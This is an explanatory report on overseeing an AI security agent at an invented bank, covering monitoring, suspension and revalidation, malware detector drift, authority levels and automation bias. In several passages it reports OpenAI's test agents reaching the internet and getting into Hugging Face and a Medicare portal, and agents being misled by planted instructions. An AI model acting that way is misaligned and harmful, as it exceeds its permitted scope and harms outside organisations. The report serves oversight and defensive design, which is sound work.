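A good threshold would not have helped with OpenAI's alert of June 27, because staff saw the alert and let the test continue. Scanning a network probably seemed less alarming in a test of hacking ability than it would have elsewhere. A security agent's actions are similarly hard to judge, because its job is to read other people's mail and search many laptops. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine identities that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". That description also fits the bank's agent on a normal day, so the bank has to compare the agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

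Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the page. The invented bank can adopt the same default by letting any analyst on duty suspend the agent without asking a manager. Only the agent's owner may restore it, after someone has explained the alert.

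The analyst blocks the agent at both the gateway and the authorisation server, after which its last token works for at most five minutes. The bank should save the agent's records and working memory before shutting it down, since they may be the only evidence of what it was doing. Laptops the agent has already isolated stay offline until an analyst reviews them.

The bank must also know where every copy of the agent is running. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models behind the attack, but it found and stopped another version on July 29. A register of deployed versions would make the bank less likely to miss one.

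If the bank suspends the agent, its analysts must investigate all of the alerts the classifier raises, about 220 a day. An attacker could provoke a suspension to overload the team. For a mild alarm, the bank might therefore let the agent go on gathering evidence and only require an analyst to approve every isolation and every closed alert. That would be the wrong response if the alarm concerned what the agent was reading.

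### Measuring the delay

A bank can judge its monitoring by detection delay, the time from an action to someone noticing it. It should separately measure how long it then takes to tell those affected. The following intervals for OpenAI's two incidents are based on dates from Infobae, The Straits Times and OpenAI's report.

| Interval | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First access until OpenAI noticed something wrong | 54 days (June 18 to August 11) | 8 days (July 11 to July 19) |
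| Until OpenAI told the affected organisation | 30 more days (to September 10) | 1 more day (to July 20) |
| Total | 84 days | 9 days |

Better detection would have shortened the first interval in each case, but the month's delay after August 11 came from a decision to wait. The figures also depend on which event they are measured from. In the July tests, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on July 8, three days before they got into Hugging Face's systems, and an alarm at that point might have prevented the attack.

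Average detection delay can be misleading because it leaves out actions that nobody detects. If OpenAI's review uncovers a breach from November 2025, its average delay will rise even though its monitoring has improved. The invented bank can measure its monitoring more fairly by testing it. Each month, staff bypass the gateway and send 20 harmless commands to spare laptops, without telling the monitoring team when. If the team notices 18, with a median delay of 12 minutes, the bank should report the two it missed alongside the median.

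How often the bank compares logs also limits how fast it can respond. If it compares them nightly, an unrecorded isolation could go unnoticed for almost 24 hours. Comparing them every five minutes reduces this to a few minutes, plus a short allowance for entries that arrive late.

### The privacy cost of full logging

The bank's agent would handle 220 alerts a day and run perhaps 40 searches for each, producing about 8,800 records a day, which are easy to store. If the log also kept everything the agent read, it would become a second mail archive, containing staff members' messages about their health or pay and any passwords the agent came across. The people who run the log could read all of it, and attackers would want it too.

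The bank can limit this by logging a reference to each email and a hash of its text, and leaving the text in the mail archive. It can later use the hash to check whether the archived text is what the agent read. But if someone has deleted the email, the bank cannot recover a planted instruction from the hash. It therefore keeps an encrypted copy of the material behind each gateway request or closed alert for 90 days, or longer if the law requires it, and two people must approve opening the copy.

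Deleting personal data from an old record changes the record's hash, which can break a hash chain. To avoid this, the bank hashes the sensitive text together with a random number and puts only that hash in the chain. When the 90 days are up, it deletes the text and the random number, and the chain still verifies. If the bank hashed the text alone, someone could guess a short message, hash the guess and check whether it matched.

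Analysing the logs can also expose their contents. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack material. It then ran a model on its own computers, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The model did in hours work that would usually take days. METR also used AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable", to read its transcripts. The bank could use a model to search for patterns, but an ordinary program should compare the logs, and an analyst should read the original records before blaming an agent or a colleague.

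## Testing whether a malware detector still works

The hypothetical bank's logs can show that its classifier scored a file 0.3 and raised no alert, but they can't show whether the file was malicious. The bank's test before release measured how well the classifier worked on that month's files. Malware and harmless software both gradually change, which is called drift, so the old result may no longer hold.

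### How flawed tests flattered malware detectors

By 2018, researchers had published scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 for Android malware detectors. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that much of this success came from how researchers had designed their tests.

The score in question, F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are right. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of malicious files it catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

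F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a tenth of all apps are malicious, a detector that flags every app has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.1, and its F1 is 0.18.

Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10 percent were malicious, within the range of estimates for Android as a whole (6 to 18.8 percent). They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. They counted an app as harmless if no product flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and excluded the rest. They then retested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid.

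Researchers usually tested malware detectors by cross-validation, which splits the samples at random into, say, ten parts, trains the detector on nine and tests it on the tenth, repeating until each part has been the test set. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split almost always puts relatives of a test sample into the training data. Some of those relatives may be newer than the sample itself. A detector in use can't rely on this advantage, because it may encounter a new family before anyone has trained it on a member of that family.

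| Test method | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split across all three years, 10 percent malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps and testing on earlier ones, 10 percent malware | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on 2014 and testing on 2015 and 2016, 10 percent malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| The same years, but 90 percent malware in training and testing | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row shows how testing with an unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decline completely. A program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on that test, so MaMaDroid's apparent rise from nearly useless to nearly perfect is not good evidence that it improved.

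The invented bank's classifier, which detects 95 percent of malicious files and raises one false alert per thousand harmless files, shows the same effect. It would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, but 0.16 on the bank's real traffic, where one file in 10,000 is malicious.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

1. Every training sample is older than every test sample.
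2. The malicious and harmless samples in each test period come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by functions that only later versions of Android offer.
3. The share of malware in the test matches the share the detector will meet in use.

Only the test data must have a realistic share of malware. A team may train on a higher share if it wants to catch more malware and can accept more false alarms.

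The bank's release test violates the third condition because the share of malware among its 2,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files is about 200 times the real share. The test is still useful if the bank reports the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, since neither depends on the mix of files. Precision and F1 do depend on the mix, so their values from this test would be misleading as forecasts.

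### Averaging a score that declines

To compare detectors that decline at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues defined a measure called area under time (AUT). If f_k is a detector's score in period k, and there are N periods, then

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ (f_k + f_(k+1)) / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

AUT is the mean of the average scores for each pair of neighbouring periods, and a detector that stayed perfect would score 1. Calculated from monthly F1 scores over two years, AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. A deep-learning detector that used the same features as DREBIN reached 0.64, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. The better choice between DREBIN and the deep-learning detector therefore depends on how long a team expects to run it before retraining.

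Suppose the invented bank's classifier has F1 scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 on the same test design in four successive quarters. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.90, 0.775 and 0.65, and their mean, the AUT, is 0.775. This is well above the classifier's latest score of 0.60, and its scores are still falling. A classifier that rose from 0.60 to 0.95 through the same values would have the same AUT. AUT is useful for choosing between products, but the bank needs the latest score and the direction of the last few to decide whether a classifier may keep its role.

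### Detection of Android malware from 2013 to 2025

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, ran a similar test over a much longer period. They collected 1,008,381 Android apps dated 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which their source had no usable entries. About 37 percent of the apps are malicious, and these include 1,380 named malware families. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for a first test. They then tested the same detectors, without retraining, on apps from every later year. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, did best in the first test and produced these averages.

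| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | Under 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The decline was uneven. Scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017 and again between 2023 and 2024, but they were higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018. A team that retested in 2020 might have wrongly concluded that the decline had ended. Individual results for 2016 and 2017 varied so widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points, that the average is not very informative for either year.

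No vendor would leave a detector without retraining for eleven years, so these figures show how fast a model's knowledge can become outdated, not how a maintained product would perform. However, *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

How quickly a detector declines also depends on the data. On an older dataset of apps from 2012 to 2018, LightGBM's F1 fell from 86 percent to 67 percent, then stayed about the same at 68 percent. *LAMDA* also breaks the rule about realistic proportions, because Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps to cover more kinds of malware. This balance makes F1 higher than it would be in real use, but it doesn't affect the share of malware the detector missed, which is the more worrying result.

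False alarms stayed rare throughout, probably because harmless apps changed less than malicious ones. This makes the decline hard to see from inside an organisation. If the detection rate of the invented bank's classifier fell from 95 to 50 percent, its true alerts would fall from 19 a day to 10, while false alerts would stay at the usual 200. Staff might not notice that half the malware was getting through, because the total would drop only from 219 to 210, and chance alone moves it by about 14 from one day to the next.

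Lowering the alert threshold may recover some of the lost detection without a new model. A small neural network in the same experiment missed 64 percent of the malware from 2018 to 2025, yet it still gave a randomly chosen malicious app a higher score than a harmless one about 84 percent of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more of that malware but raised more false alarms. The bank should therefore check the scores of missed files before it decides what to repair. A lower threshold could help if most of them scored between 0.6 and 0.8, but if they scored close to zero, only retraining or another detector will help.

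### Sending unfamiliar files to an analyst

A classifier normally labels every file malicious or harmless, even files unlike anything in its training data. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) develops an alternative called classification with rejection, in which the system sets aside files it is likely to misclassify for an expert to examine. The method builds on an earlier one, Transcend, and both use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares each new case with known ones. The researchers tested their version on five years of malware data.

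At the invented bank, the check could work like this for files that the classifier considers harmless:

1. The bank sets aside 1,999 files that it knows to be harmless and that the classifier did not train on. These are the calibration samples.
2. It measures how badly each one fits the harmless class, for example by how far its features lie from those of the most similar harmless files.
3. A new file arrives, and the classifier scores it 0.3, too low for an alert. The bank measures the new file's fit in the same way.
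4. It counts the calibration samples that fit as badly or worse. Suppose there are nine.
5. It computes a p-value: (9 + 1) / (1,999 + 1) = 0.005. If new files resemble the calibration samples, only about one harmless file in 200 would fit this badly.
6. If the p-value is at or below a limit chosen in advance, the file goes to an analyst. Otherwise the bank accepts the classifier's answer.

For files the classifier flags, the bank would repeat the procedure with malicious calibration samples. A poor fit with those samples suggests a false alarm or a new kind of malware, and either would be worth reporting to the analyst who opens the alert.

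The limit has to match how many analysts are available. With 200,000 files a day, a limit of 0.005 would send them about 1,000 files even if nothing had changed. To keep that number near 100, the bank would need a limit of 0.0005, which is also the lowest p-value that 1,999 calibration samples can produce. Analysts would then see only files that fit worse than every calibration sample, so one very unusual calibration sample could let a lot of malware through. A calibration set ten times larger would make the limit more reliable.

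The bank can also use the number of rejected files to detect a change in the files before anyone establishes which ones are malicious. If it expects 100 rejections a day and gets 300, the files have changed.

The method fails when malware resembles the calibration samples. An attacker who hides malicious code inside a copy of a popular program may produce a file that fits the harmless class very well, because the p-value measures how unusual a file is, not what it does. The method also fails when a file that used to be harmless becomes a sign of an attack without changing. For example, if attackers begin using a remote-support tool that the bank's own staff have used for years, the tool will still resemble the calibration samples.

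It can also overwhelm analysts with harmless files that are merely unfamiliar. If the bank installs a new accounting program on every laptop, thousands of them may arrive in a day. The statistical guarantee behind the p-value holds only while new files come from the same source as the calibration samples, which is no longer true after drift. A low p-value still indicates that something is different, but the bank cannot read it as an error rate until it collects new calibration samples with trustworthy labels.

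Evidence that a method detects drift can also mislead. Haque and colleagues applied a related test to ten malware families, marking a sample as drifted if it lay unusually far from the families the model had learned. They report that the drifted samples were clearly farther away than the others, but this result was almost certain because they had used distance to choose the drifted samples. It would be more useful to check whether the classifier made more mistakes on the drifted samples.

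### The wait for confirmed attacks

Pendlebury and colleagues did not use apps from after 2016, partly because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. The bank can't wait that long, because it has to decide this month whether to trust its classifier.

The delay makes recent results look too good. Suppose the invented bank receives 100 malicious files in January. The classifier catches 90, and analysts confirm them within days. It misses the other ten, and staff find only two of those by the end of the month. The classifier has then caught 90 of 92 confirmed attacks, so its detection rate appears to be 98 percent. Once staff find the remaining eight, perhaps a year later, January's rate falls to 90 percent. The bank should therefore compare each month's rate after the same interval, such as 90 days.

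The bank can find malicious files that the classifier missed by keeping the hash of every file and looking all of them up again after 30, 90 and 365 days, when antivirus companies may have recognised more of the malicious ones. Investigations that began elsewhere, such as with a stolen password, can also lead back to a missed file. Checking more alerts will not reveal these files, because they caused no alerts, and checking a random sample of the other files will reveal few. If the classifier misses one malicious file a day among 200,000, analysts who examined 1,000 random files every day would find one about every 200 days.

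Even accurate labels leave uncertainty if there are few of them. For a measured detection rate p based on n confirmed attacks, the approximate 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If a detector catches 95 of 100 attacks, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 91 to 99 percent. Halving that margin to 2.1 points takes four times as many attacks, or 400, and a well-defended bank may wait months for that many.

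The formula assumes that the attacks are independent. If one criminal group sends the bank 60 slightly altered copies of a program, the classifier will probably catch nearly all of them or nearly none, so the bank learns little more from them than from one copy. A good overall rate can also hide a serious gap. If five of the 400 attacks belong to a new family and the classifier misses all five but catches 375 of the other 395, the overall rate is still about 94 percent, which is within the margin of error around 95 percent. The bank should count each family separately and treat a run of misses in one family as a separate finding.

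### Why the agent needs repeated runs

The classifier gives the same score to the same file every time, so one run per file is enough. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the bank's agent may investigate an old alert correctly in one run and close it by mistake in the next.

Suppose the agent wrongly closes a particular kind of alert one time in ten. A single test run has a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. Ten runs have a 65 percent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 30 runs have a 96 percent chance.

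Repeating the test also separates faults that look alike in a single run. Two agents might each handle about 90 of 100 past alerts correctly. One mishandles the same ten alerts every time, perhaps because all ten involve password-protected attachments, and the bank can send such alerts straight to analysts. The other has a one-in-ten chance of mishandling any alert, so the bank has no rule for picking out the risky ones. An attacker who sends that agent ten slightly different emails has a good chance of getting at least one mishandled.

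However, running the same alerts more times is no substitute for testing more alerts. If testers run 20 alerts 20 times each, they have 400 results but only 20 situations, and they learn little about the kinds of attack those 20 leave out. With a fixed budget, the bank might run most alerts a few times and run many times only those where a mistake would do the most damage, such as alerts that contain planted instructions.

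### What US bank supervisors expect

Banks had to test models long before they used them for security, because a faulty credit or pricing model can lose a lot of money. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing this risk. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7, became a common reference for testing models in finance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017.

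On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The new version keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and can get it changed. The experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing for others to act on them.

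The agencies divide validation into an assessment of the model's design, a comparison of its outputs with what happened, and continuing monitoring after release. They set no fixed interval for validation; the frequency depends on the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data are available. Validation usually comes before first use, but if an urgent need prevents this, the agencies suggest limiting how the bank uses the model or watching it more closely. They also expect banks to validate products they buy, even when a vendor withholds its code and data.

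If the invented bank were in the United States, this guidance would not treat every part of its security system the same way. The agencies define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A classifier that gives files a score between 0 and 1 seems to meet that definition, although the agencies do not mention security classifiers and had mainly financial losses in mind. The definition excludes software that follows fixed rules, such as the gateway. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", which leaves out the investigating agent.

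The guidance has limited force even where it applies. It is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. In June the agencies were still only planning to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including AI agents, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

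The OCC has since addressed the gap for its own examiners with a framework, published on November 4, for evaluating banks' use of generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) advises that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

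Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes with a new prompt or a supplier's update. Steptoe also points out that giving an agent more authority can change its risk even if the model stays the same. A bank that retests only after model updates would miss this change in risk.

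Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that US regulators have asked banks whether they use agents in cyber defence, what limits they set and how they can shut the agents down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The invented bank might therefore have to explain to an examiner how it tests its agent, even though there is no guidance on how to do those tests.

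### When the bank retests and what it withdraws

Revalidation means retesting a deployed model, on a schedule or after a change, to decide whether it may keep its role. The invented bank does both because scheduled tests alone would be too slow for an outbreak, and tests triggered only by events would miss gradual drift. The limits below are also invented.

| Trigger | What the bank tests | Until the test is complete |
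|---|---|---|
| 90 days since the classifier's last test, or 30 days since the agent's | The classifier on newly confirmed files, and the agent on past alerts with repeated runs | No change |
| A new model version, alert threshold, set of instructions or tool | Everything in the release procedure | The new version or setting has no authority |
| A new permission for the agent | Past alerts in which the agent could have misused it | The permission stays off |
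| Twice the usual number of rejected files for three days | The classifier on 200 of those files, after analysts have labelled them | Analysts also examine files scoring from 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Three missed files from one malware family | The classifier on every available sample of that family | A fixed rule blocks the known samples |
| One malicious alert that the agent closed | The agent on that alert, 30 times, and on similar ones | Analysts review all its closures |

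The agent's 30-day test interval matches the lifetime of its gateway policy, so its owner has a recent test result when she decides whether to renew the agent's authority.

If the classifier fails a test, the agent should lose the powers that depended on the result. Two of its powers depend on the classifier: isolating a laptop that has a recent alert, and closing alerts that score below 0.9. If false alerts surge, many harmless laptops will have a recent alert, so the agent can isolate the laptops of innocent staff. If the classifier scores malware too low, the agent can close alerts that an analyst should have seen.

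The bank therefore adopts the following rule:

1. If the classifier raises more than 400 false alerts in a day, twice the usual number, the gateway sends every isolation request to an analyst.
2. Each week, testers run the classifier on 50 malware samples that other organisations have reported in the past seven days. If it catches fewer than 40, the agent may not close alerts without review.
3. Each quarter, testers measure detection on the latest 400 confirmed attacks that are at least 90 days old. If the lower end of the 95 percent range is below 90 percent, the agent again loses the power to close alerts, and the bank begins replacing the classifier.
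4. If the agent fails its own test, it loses both powers but may go on gathering evidence.
5. If a required test is missing or out of date, the gateway treats it as failed.

Analysts can respond fastest to false alerts because they can usually recognise them the same day. The weekly test is less precise, but it can still distinguish a sound classifier from a badly outdated one. A classifier that catches 90 percent of new samples would fail the test by chance about one week in a hundred, while one that catches 70 percent would fail about nine weeks in ten.

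To pass the quarterly test, the classifier has to catch at least 371 of 400 attacks. A classifier with a true detection rate of 95 percent would fail about 2 percent of the time, and one that had declined to 90 percent would pass about 4 percent of the time. With only 100 attacks, it would have to catch 95, and a classifier with a true rate of 95 percent would fail nearly four times in ten. The bank would then withdraw authority needlessly so often that staff would probably start to ignore the rule. Waiting for 400 attacks makes the result several months out of date, so the bank also needs the weekly test.

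Under the third condition, the classifier loses its authority when the results are doubtful. A more lenient bank might withdraw authority only when the whole range lay below 90 percent. That would be reasonable for a model that only sorts a queue, but this one helps decide whether an attack gets any human attention, so the bank prefers to accept some extra work for its analysts.

Withdrawal changes "allow" to "review" at the gateway, and the classifier still raises alerts. The bank can reinstall the previous approved version, but only after that version passes the same test, since an older classifier may be even worse at detecting new malware. In an emergency, the bank can use a new version before validation is complete, as the US agencies allow, but an analyst must approve each action that relies on it.

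The gateway reads signed test results from the model register and applies the rule automatically. Otherwise the decision would fall to the head of security operations, who owns the agent and whose team would have to do its work if it lost its powers. She may not restore those powers until testers from outside her department sign a passing result, and the bank gives them the authority to refuse.

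## Who decides on an alert in a security operations centre

The invented bank can use testing to find out whether its agent works well enough to keep its powers. The bank still has to choose those powers, which mostly means deciding how much the agent may do with an alert before an analyst gets involved.

In a security operations centre, a junior analyst usually reads a new alert first. They gather evidence from logs and other tools, judge whether the activity is harmless, and either close the alert or escalate it to a senior colleague. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of about fourteen months in a university's centre, found that analysts also rely on local knowledge of the organisation's systems, users and recurring alerts. A model without that knowledge makes predictable mistakes. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), an interview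 study of 25 people who work in these centres, one manager said that a language model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft, because both involve large encrypted transfers at night.

### Why a score is not a decision

Suppose an organisation much larger than the bank records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its model detects 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless events. The results for one day are:

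- True alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 99 / 1,099 ≈ 9 percent
- Review time at five minutes an alert: 1,099 × 5 = 5,495 minutes, or about 92 hours

If each analyst can spend six hours of a shift on alerts, the organisation needs 16 analysts every day to look at each alert once. Acting automatically on every alert would instead disrupt about 1,000 innocent people or machines a day. Neither approach is workable. Catching every attack would barely change these figures, since it would add only one true alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would leave about 199 alerts a day, half of them real, and reviewing them all would take under 17 hours.

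Further evidence can help separate real attacks from false alarms. Suppose an agent checks whether each flagged machine has contacted an internet address that no other machine has. This is true of 60 percent of the real attacks and 2 percent of the false alarms. The check produces a group of 79 alerts, of which 59, or about 75 percent, are real attacks. The other 1,020 alerts still contain 40 attacks and would take 85 hours to review. The organisation therefore has to decide who may act on the first group and who may close alerts in the second.

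The right probability for acting depends on the action. Let p be the probability that the alert is real. Let B be the harm that acting now would prevent, compared with waiting for an analyst, and C the harm of acting wrongly until someone reverses the action. Acting at once is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C).

Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop wastes two hours of work, while immediately isolating an infected one saves 18 hours of repairs. The threshold for isolation is then 2 / (2 + 18), or 10 percent. An unsorted alert, at 9 percent, is just below the threshold, and one from the 75 percent group is well above it. Wrongly isolating a payments server might waste 400 hours, and quickly isolating an infected one might save 100, so the threshold is 80 percent and even an alert from the 75 percent group is below it.

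A classifier's score can't replace this calculation. The program on the loan officer's laptop scored 0.91, but that doesn't mean it had a 91 percent chance of being malicious, because fewer than one in ten of the invented bank's alerts is real. The score also contains no information about B or C.

### Four levels of authority

An organisation can give a model four levels of authority over an action:

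1. **Advise.** The model recommends an action, and a person carries it out.
2. **Act after approval.** The model prepares the action, and nothing happens until a person agrees.
3. **Act unless vetoed.** The model announces the action and takes it after a set time if nobody objects.
4. **Act and report.** The model takes the action at once, and a person reviews it afterwards.

An agent can have a different level for each action. The fictional bank sets each level by considering how much harm a mistake or a delay would do and how easily someone could reverse the mistake.

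| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversal | Cost of waiting | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an ordinary staff laptop | One person loses some working time | Minutes | High, as malware may spread | Act and report, within the gateway's caps |
| Move a suspicious email out of every mailbox | Staff may miss a genuine message | Minutes, from a holding folder | Moderate, as someone may open it | Act unless vetoed within ten minutes |
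| Disable an account | One person loses access to everything | Minutes, though a missed deadline may be permanent | High if an attacker has the password | Act after approval |
| Isolate a server | Customers may lose a service | Possibly hours | High | Act after approval |
| Erase a laptop | Work and evidence disappear | Impossible | Low once the laptop is isolated | Advise |
| Close an alert that scores below 0.9 | An attack may continue unnoticed | Easy, but only if someone notices | Low | Act and report |

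The last row doesn't fit the criteria well, because wrongly closing an alert can do more damage than wrongly isolating a laptop, and closing an alert is never urgent. The bank lets the agent close these alerts because analysts have too little time to investigate them all, so the bank needs to check a sample of the closures afterwards.

The email rule would have to be added to the gateway's policy, because the gateway denies any action the policy does not list. The rule also shows the weakness of a veto, since silence counts as agreement. If analysts open only 30 percent of the notices within ten minutes, the agent acts without review in the other 70 percent of cases. The bank should record whether anyone opened each notice, because an analyst who said nothing may not have considered it.

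*CyberAId* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for financial firms, with three tiers. Agents act alone on reversible steps, such as blocking an address already known to be malicious. In ambiguous cases, the system compares an agent's confidence with a threshold to decide whether to involve a person. Severe actions that are hard to reverse need explicit approval. The middle tier is the least convincing, because an agent fooled by planted text may be very confident. Fatouros and colleagues plan to test the system in four financial settings but have not yet reported results.

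Other guidance supports at least the separation between recommending an action and carrying it out. ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors and security staff, cites advice to this effect from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP also advises requiring approval for all sensitive actions. Approval works only if "sensitive" covers few enough actions for people to consider each request properly.

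### What analysts ask language models to do

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Only about 4 percent of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. About 31 percent concerned computer commands, most often what a command did, while 22 percent asked the model to write or edit text and 11 percent involved code.

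Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to receive evidence and make the decision themselves, but the study's set-up could also explain their findings. The model had no access to eSentire's internal systems, and analysts could not give it confidential data, so it often lacked the facts needed for a verdict. Analysts may ask for verdicts much more often if an agent can search the logs itself.

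The analysts were also volunteers, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries. Nobody measured whether the answers made investigations faster or more accurate. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) also notes this limitation. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, plans a follow-up using two years of data and analysts' accounts of their experience.

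In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what practitioners say about language models by analysing 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025. The posts mostly described the models as aids to a person's decision. Fewer described models sorting alerts under supervision, and very few described models that could stop an attack on their own. The researchers could not verify the posters' jobs, and what people discuss online may differ from what their employers have installed.

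The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, above invented facts and data leaks. They worried that an analyst would believe a model that called an attack harmless. Most wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and people to make the final check. In the example of 1,000,000 events, though, doubling the false-alarm rate to 0.2 percent would raise review time from 92 to 175 hours a day, and tired analysts might rely on the model even more.

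### How analysts perform when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by isolating a healthy server. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it.

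*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured both errors among security analysts in a randomised trial at Microsoft. The trial tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails staff have reported as suspicious. The 167 analysts, all from outside the company, each judged 25 real emails. One group worked without AI. A second saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for each email, with the emails it judged malicious first. A third saw the emails in the same order as the second but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

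The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono added errors. In each queue, he changed the verdict on one malicious email to harmless and on one harmless email to malicious, with a plausible reason for each. He told the second group how accurate the agent usually was.

| Agent's verdict | What the analyst got wrong | Without AI | With the agent's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
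| Wrongly "harmless" | Missed a malicious email | 17% | 46% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | Flagged a harmless email | 48% | 54% |
| Correctly "harmless" | Flagged a harmless email | 35% | 14% |

The verdicts made analysts much more likely to miss an attack that the agent had called harmless. The small rise in the second row could easily be due to chance. Analysts therefore seem to have checked the agent's verdict when it called an alert an attack, but accepted it when it called an alert harmless. The first row rests on only 108 decisions, because each analyst saw just one attack that the agent had called harmless, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

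Bono nevertheless concludes that the agent should close the emails it judges harmless, because analysts usually agree with those verdicts and add little by reviewing them. If the agent made no mistakes, analysts who checked only the remaining emails would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working alone. If a fifth of the emails were malicious, and the agent caught 80 percent of them and was right in 80 percent of its malicious verdicts, analysts would find 3.1 times as many.

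His own figures show the downside of this saving. Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, of which 119 are malicious, about the same proportion as in Microsoft's sample. An agent with the same 80 percent accuracy wrongly calls 24 malicious emails harmless and correctly identifies 857 harmless ones. The trial's error rates give these results for the emails the agent calls harmless.

| Who handles them | Attacks missed | Harmless emails flagged |
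|---|---|---|
| The agent closes them | 24 | 0 |
| Analysts review them and see the verdict | 11 | About 120 |
| Analysts review them without AI | 4 | About 300 |

Even analysts influenced by the verdict would catch 13 of the 24 attacks. Whether this justifies 881 reviews depends on how much damage a successful attack email can do. Analysts without AI would catch the most attacks but also raise far more false alarms, so hiding the verdict has a drawback.

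The trial has other limits. Microsoft was testing its own product, the analysts did not know the organisation whose mail they were reading, and their pay depended partly on speed. Dropzone AI, which sells agents for security operations, describes a Cloud Security Alliance study of 148 people in which AI made analysts 22 to 29 percent more accurate and 45 to 61 percent faster. Those averages may well be right, but they can hide the kind of failure seen in Bono's trial, because a tool that is usually correct raises average accuracy even if people accept all of its mistakes.

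Experiments outside security suggest that automation bias varies a lot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies but not in four others. Most of the nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy had about 60 percent lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy tasks. This may reflect the academy's training or the kind of people it admits. But Bono's result is a reason not to assume that expertise solves the problem, since his analysts were professionals doing a familiar type of work.

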